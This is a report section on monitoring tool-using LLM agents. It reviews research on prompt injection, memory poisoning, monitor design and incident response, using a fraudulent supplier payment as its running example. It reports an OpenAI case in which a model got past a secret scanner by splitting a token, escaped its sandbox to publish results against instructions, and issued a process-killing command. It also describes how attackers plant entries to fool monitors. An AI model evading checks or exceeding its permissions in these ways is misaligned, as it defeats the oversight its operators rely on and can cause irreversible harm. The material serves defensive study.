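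In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026) replayed recorded AgentDojo runs to measure how much it helps a monitor to remember earlier steps. They describe two banking runs in which the agent reads the inbox, looks up past transactions and sends money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier who appears in the past transactions. In the attacked run, it goes to an account that appears only in an email. A rule that flagged every transfer caught 79.2% of the successful banking attacks but also flagged 44.0% of the harmless runs. A rule that flagged only payees missing from earlier account data caught 70.0% of the attacks and flagged 24.0% of the harmless runs. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, so this was a drop from 11 false alarms to six, but the same change removed 75 false alarms from 700 harmless runs pooled across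 models.

An attacker can also write to the history that a monitor relies on. When the researchers planted a line listing the attacker's account, formatted like a directory entry, 94% of the previously flagged banking runs no longer raised an alarm. They fixed this by changing the rule to count an account as known only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted line then had no effect, and the rule's detection and false alarms stayed the same.

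Monday's edit would defeat even the improved rule, because Friday's lookup is genuine but the register returns false information. Kekatos and colleagues exclude attackers who have compromised the tool being queried. They also propose requiring explicit confirmation for any new payee, but could not test this on AgentDojo because the user sends only one message, at the start, so none of the 6,899 runs contains an approval. The recordings also lack timestamps, so they can't be used to test rules with time limits.

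In *Sapien*, Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a Google system in which a language model writes a stateful policy for each task. For "Pay my Acme invoice", the agent must first read the invoice list, and may then pay only Acme and only an amount on the list. To test the policies, they assumed that an attacker fully controlled the agent and looked for any permitted sequence of calls that would achieve the attacker's goal. On Toolathlon, a benchmark of long tasks, policies written by Gemini 3.8 Flash ruled out 64.6% of 212 attacks, compared with 32.4% for a plain list of allowed tools. On AgentDojo, the policies ruled out 93–95% of attacks, compared with 83–87% for the tool list. With the policies, the agent completed one to five fewer of AgentDojo's 97 tasks than without a policy.

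Memory therefore helps most when the attack uses the same tools as the task. But each Sapien policy covers a single task, so Friday's policy would contain no record of Monday's edit.

### Memory poisoning

A false account number can also remain in the agent's memory. In memory poisoning, an attacker plants content there that influences a later session. After reading the thief's email, the accounts agent might save a note that the supplier now uses account 9417, then retrieve it on Friday when it processes the supplier's invoice. By then the email is no longer in the prompt, so a filter on incoming mail has nothing to examine. If several agents share a memory, the note can mislead an agent that never exchanged a message with the one that wrote it.

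Xiong, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *MAPLE-Guard*, put checks at four points in a note's life:

1. When an agent writes a note, the guard rejects it if it contains patterns typical of passwords and other secrets, quarantines it if it looks dangerous, and marks it as unverified if it is merely doubtful.
2. When an agent searches its memory, the guard keeps risky notes out of the prompt.
3. Before a private note enters shared memory, the guard applies a stricter test.
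4. Before another agent reuses a shared note, the guard checks that the note is active and that this agent may read it.

Ordinary code calculates a risk score from eight signals:

*r* = *w*₁*r*₁ + … + *w*₈*r*₈

Each signal lies between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 1. The largest weights go to the note's source (0.24) and signs that it has passed between agents (0.20). Other signals are based on wording, such as claims that a note has been validated. A score of 0.48 keeps a note out of the prompt, and 0.34 keeps it out of shared memory.

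With these weights, a plain note taken from the thief's email would score only about 0.2. It comes from outside but contains no instructions or suspicious claims. The accounts agent could probably store and reuse it, but the guard would block it from shared memory because a separate rule bars notes marked as external.

Xiong and colleagues tested groups of eight agents running on Gemma 4 31B over three rounds of discussion. The attacker controlled three agents in each group. The researchers compared MAPLE-Guard with PIGuard, the text classifier, which in this test screened notes as agents retrieved them. In the table, an answer is "harmed" if an honest agent retrieved a poisoned note and failed the task.

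| Test | Harmed: no defence | Harmed: PIGuard | Harmed: MAPLE-Guard | Solved: no defence | Solved: PIGuard | Solved: MAPLE-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 75.1% | 55.6% | 5.8% | 22.0% | 14.7% | 56.2% |
| Long user histories (LongMemEval) | 67.8% | 4.1% | 0.7% | 38.2% | 55.4% | 42.3% |
| Choosing app actions (AppWorld) | 68.8% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 24.1% | 24.8% | 95.3% |
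| Common sense (CSQA) | 28.7% | 22.5% | 21.8% | 75.1% | 78.5% | 78.7% |
| Attacks through tools (InjectAgent) | 84.4% | 32.3% | 56.1% | 14.8% | 60.5% | 33.3% |

Against the three attacks on memory, in the first three rows, MAPLE-Guard left the fewest harmed answers, but agents with PIGuard solved more of the tasks about long user histories. PIGuard did much better on both measures against attacks through tools. MAPLE-Guard's results also depend on the benchmark's answer key, and a company would rarely have one. After each task, the guard raised or lowered its trust in the notes the agents had used, depending on whether their answer matched the key. In a separate AppWorld experiment, the full system solved 88.4% of tasks, with 0.1% of answers harmed. Without the answer key, it solved 67.7%, with 16.3% harmed, which is only slightly better than a version that kept the key but checked notes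 only at retrieval (65.0% solved, 21.6% harmed).

The accounts office would get feedback when an unpaid supplier complained, perhaps weeks later. The attackers in these tests also did not know about the guard. With 30 agents instead of eight, the guard reduced harmed answers only from 26.5% to 23.2%.

### MI9 and departures from normal behaviour

*MI9* (Wang, Singhal and colleagues, 2025), a framework developed at the bank Barclays, combines a statistical monitor with rules that track earlier events. It has six parts: a score for how much oversight an agent needs, a common format for logging the agent's actions and plans, permissions that can change with its goals, rules about sequences of events, detection of unusual behaviour, and responses that escalate in steps.

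One of the sequence rules covers bank transfers. When the agent calls the transfer tool, the monitor starts a 60-second timer and raises an alarm if no manager approves in time. This prevents a loss only if the harness also holds the transfer until a manager approves it. MI9 normally deletes a rule's record when the agent's session ends, so by Friday it would have no record of Monday's edit.

To detect unusual behaviour, MI9 compares the agent's recent mix of actions, *P*, with a baseline for the same goal, *Q*. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

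JS(*P*, *Q*) = ½ *D*(*P* ‖ *M*) + ½ *D*(*Q* ‖ *M*), where *M* = (*P* + *Q*)/2

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of frequencies is from another. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical behaviour to 1 for no overlap. Suppose the accounts agent makes 500 calls a week and has never edited an account number. One edit in a week gives a result of about 0.001, which is too small for any practical threshold to flag. This kind of measure can detect an agent that suddenly edits a hundred records, but detecting a single edit requires an explicit rule.

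The evaluation of MI9 used 1,033 synthetic scenarios. Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs for each monitoring system and scored the results. Wang and colleagues report that MI9 detected 99.81% of violations, compared with 93.98% and 68.52% for two combinations of existing tools. These results are weak evidence of how MI9 would perform in a working system. Violations that a model writes into a log are likely to be easier to find than those a real agent commits, and models from the same family may represent violations in similar ways. The reported false-positive rate is the share of alarms that were false, rather than the share of harmless items flagged. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that MI9 still needs testing on live systems and against attackers who target the monitor itself.

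Even in these favourable conditions, MI9 stopped only 57.8% of attempted violations.

### OpenAI's long-running model

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes real failures that checks on single actions had missed. The company had given staff limited access to a model trained to work on its own for very long periods. In one case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. After a scanner detected a login token in its code and blocked it, the model split the token into two disguised pieces and joined them only when the program ran, so the complete token never appeared in the text the scanner examined.

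OpenAI paused access and built a monitor that reviews the whole run for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue. The company also trained the model to remember its instructions better over long runs, and wrote new tests based on the failures.

To test the monitoring, OpenAI replayed "a small set" of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. It says that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions and that those they missed were all low-severity. It does not give the number of situations, the share of bad actions caught or the rate of false alarms. The model may not have attempted the same thing in each replay, so a run without incident might mean that the safeguards had worked or that there was nothing to catch. One miss classed as low-severity was a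 command to kill every process the model could reach on a machine, and it did no damage only because it timed out.

OpenAI also reports no serious circumvention in the several weeks after it restored limited access. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only circumvention that somebody noticed. The post is good evidence that agents in practice take harmful sequences of steps that each look acceptable, but we can't estimate from it how often a monitor of whole runs would stop such sequences.

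### Responding to an alarm

A company can respond to an alarm in several ways, which differ in how fast they are, how easily the company can reverse them, and how much harm a mistake does.

| Response | Speed | Can the company reverse it? | Cost if the alarm is false | Effect if the alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block the call | Before the call runs | Yes, by allowing a retry | One retry or a late payment | Prevents this action, but the agent may try another route |
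| Ask a person | Minutes or hours | Yes, while the call waits | Delay and staff time | Prevents harm if the person recognises it |
| Pause the session | Seconds | Yes, by resuming | All work in the session waits | Stops further actions |
| Roll back | After the action | Only if later work was saved | Legitimate changes may be lost | Restores files and records, but not money or secrets |
| Revoke credentials | Seconds, if prepared | Yes, by issuing new ones | Everything that uses them stops | Ends access but repairs nothing |

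Rolling back suits a coding agent whose edits are all in version control, but it fails once the effects have left the company's systems. In another of OpenAI's cases, staff had told the model to post its results only to an internal chat. After an hour, it found a way out of its sandbox and published them on GitHub, where a public contest was collecting entries. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other contestants had already read it, and six later record-breaking entries cite it.

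For irreversible actions like this, the check has to come before execution. Kekatos and colleagues measured when a broader set of their rules would have fired during successful AgentDojo attacks on GPT-4o. In 52% of cases a rule fired before the final harmful call, in 18% only at that call, and in 30% never. Early warnings came a median of one tool call ahead. A person reading alerts would rarely have time to act, so the harness has to hold the call automatically.

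Whether to hold an action depends on the probability that it is harmful, *p*, the loss if it goes ahead, *L*, and the cost of checking, *c*. Checking is worthwhile on average if:

*pL* > *c*

If a phone call to the supplier costs the company €10 in staff time, a €1,840 payment is worth checking whenever the chance of fraud exceeds about 0.5%. If a clerk can restore a changed record for €5, a €10 check before the change would never be worthwhile, provided the company finds the mistake before anyone relies on the record. The clerk can undo Monday's edit cheaply until Friday, so a slow review of each day's changes would be enough to catch it, but Friday's payment needs an immediate check.

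Blocking a call also causes little disruption because the agent can carry on. When the classifier in Claude Code's auto mode refuses a call, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer approach. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the harness stops the agent and returns the decision to a person. If nobody is there to ask, it ends the process.

At the published false-positive rate of 0.4%, an agent would reach 20 mistaken refusals after about 5,000 harmless calls sent to the classifier, so the limit should seldom interrupt ordinary work. The limit also lets a misguided agent attempt a dangerous action several times. If each attempt independently had a 17% chance of getting past the classifier, at least one of three attempts would succeed 43% of the time. The real figure is probably lower, because a classifier that has refused an action will tend to refuse a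 close variant too. A rule for payments could reasonably stop the agent at the first refusal.

### The SANS and AWS guidance

In September 2026, Help Net Security reported on guidance by Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff. According to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*, the guidance recommends responding to a serious incident on four layers at once:

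- revoke the agent's credentials and suspend its sessions;
- block outgoing network traffic;
- disable its tools and preserve its current state;
- restrict its access to data and record more of what it does.

Acting on all four makes sense because each leaves gaps. The SANS Institute points out that a single agent may hold credentials for a cloud provider, an email system, a code repository and several other services. Revoking one may leave the rest working. The guidance also calls for circuit breakers, which suspend an agent automatically when it crosses a threshold. It calls for backups that the agent's credentials can't reach, because a hijacked agent could otherwise destroy the copies needed to repair its damage.

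AWS's *Agentic security*, a summary of the same guidance, distinguishes behaviour that software should contain immediately from behaviour that needs human judgement. Companies have to decide in advance which behaviour belongs in each group. *Incident Response Preparation for AI Systems* (Saul, 2025) reports the AWS incident team's observation that the customers who respond fastest have prepared their identity controls, logs and containment decisions beforehand.

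Stopping an agent automatically can also cause damage. Wang and colleagues warn that shutting down a trading agent mid-task may leave the bank exposed to price changes. If a circuit breaker stopped the accounts agent after it had paid an invoice but before it had recorded the payment, the next session might pay again. MI9 therefore offers gentler steps, such as replacing the agent's tools with read-only versions, or letting it finish its current task but start nothing new, though letting it finish is a poor choice if that task is the theft.

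### Thirty days of baseline data

Rittenhouse and Johnson recommend monitoring the highest-risk agents first and collecting at least 30 days of data on their normal behaviour before tuning detection rules. Models of human activity are a bad substitute, since a coding agent that starts many processes at once looks abnormal even when it is working properly.

Help Net Security notes that the riskiest agents run for a month before anyone has tuned the rules meant to detect their misbehaviour. It also points to the guidance's main answer, default deny for tool calls, which needs no baseline and works from the first day. This protection is weakest against harm done through permitted calls, where a baseline would have been most useful.

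An attack during the month can also become part of the baseline. If ten of the accounts agent's 2,000 monthly emails are fraudulent, the agent may act on some of them, and that behaviour would be recorded as normal. AWS recommends a baseline that keeps adapting, which stays current when the agent's model changes, but an attacker may be able to shift it gradually.

MI9 would start with strict thresholds or borrow a baseline from a similar agent, and relax the thresholds as data accumulates. The accounts office could instead have a clerk approve every payment for the first month. No payment would then depend on an untuned detector, but the data would come from a supervised agent, which may behave differently from an unsupervised one. The rule about unconfirmed suppliers can run from the start because it depends on what the company permits and needs no baseline of the agent's usual behavior.

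### When the monitor itself fails

A monitor can crash, lose its connection or take too long to respond. The system fails open if tool calls then go ahead unchecked, and fails closed if they stop. *ActGov* (2026) describes a monitor that fails closed by construction, because the harness runs a tool only if the verdict is "allowed", so a missing verdict blocks the call.

MI9, by contrast, processes log entries as they come when they arrive too late for it to put them in order. Wang and colleagues say this can cause missed violations but never false alarms. They defend the choice by arguing that wrongly halting legitimate work often costs a company more than an occasional miss. That may be true of a customer-service agent, but it is hard to accept for large payments.

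Suppose a monitor works 99.9% of the time, which leaves about 43 minutes of failure a month. If the accounts agent fails closed, some invoices are paid up to 43 minutes late. If it fails open, payments go unchecked for those 43 minutes, and an attacker who can overload the monitor can choose when this happens. Failing closed lets the same attacker halt the company's payments, but that is seldom as bad as losing the money. The choice can differ by tool, so the agent could keep reading email and looking up suppliers during an outage while its payments wait.

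A monitor with memory can also fail open without appearing to fail. If it restarts on Wednesday with an empty list of unconfirmed suppliers, it will still answer every request promptly, but it will approve Friday's payment. The company has to store the list somewhere that survives a restart and that the agent can't edit, and the monitor should refuse payments until it has reloaded the list.
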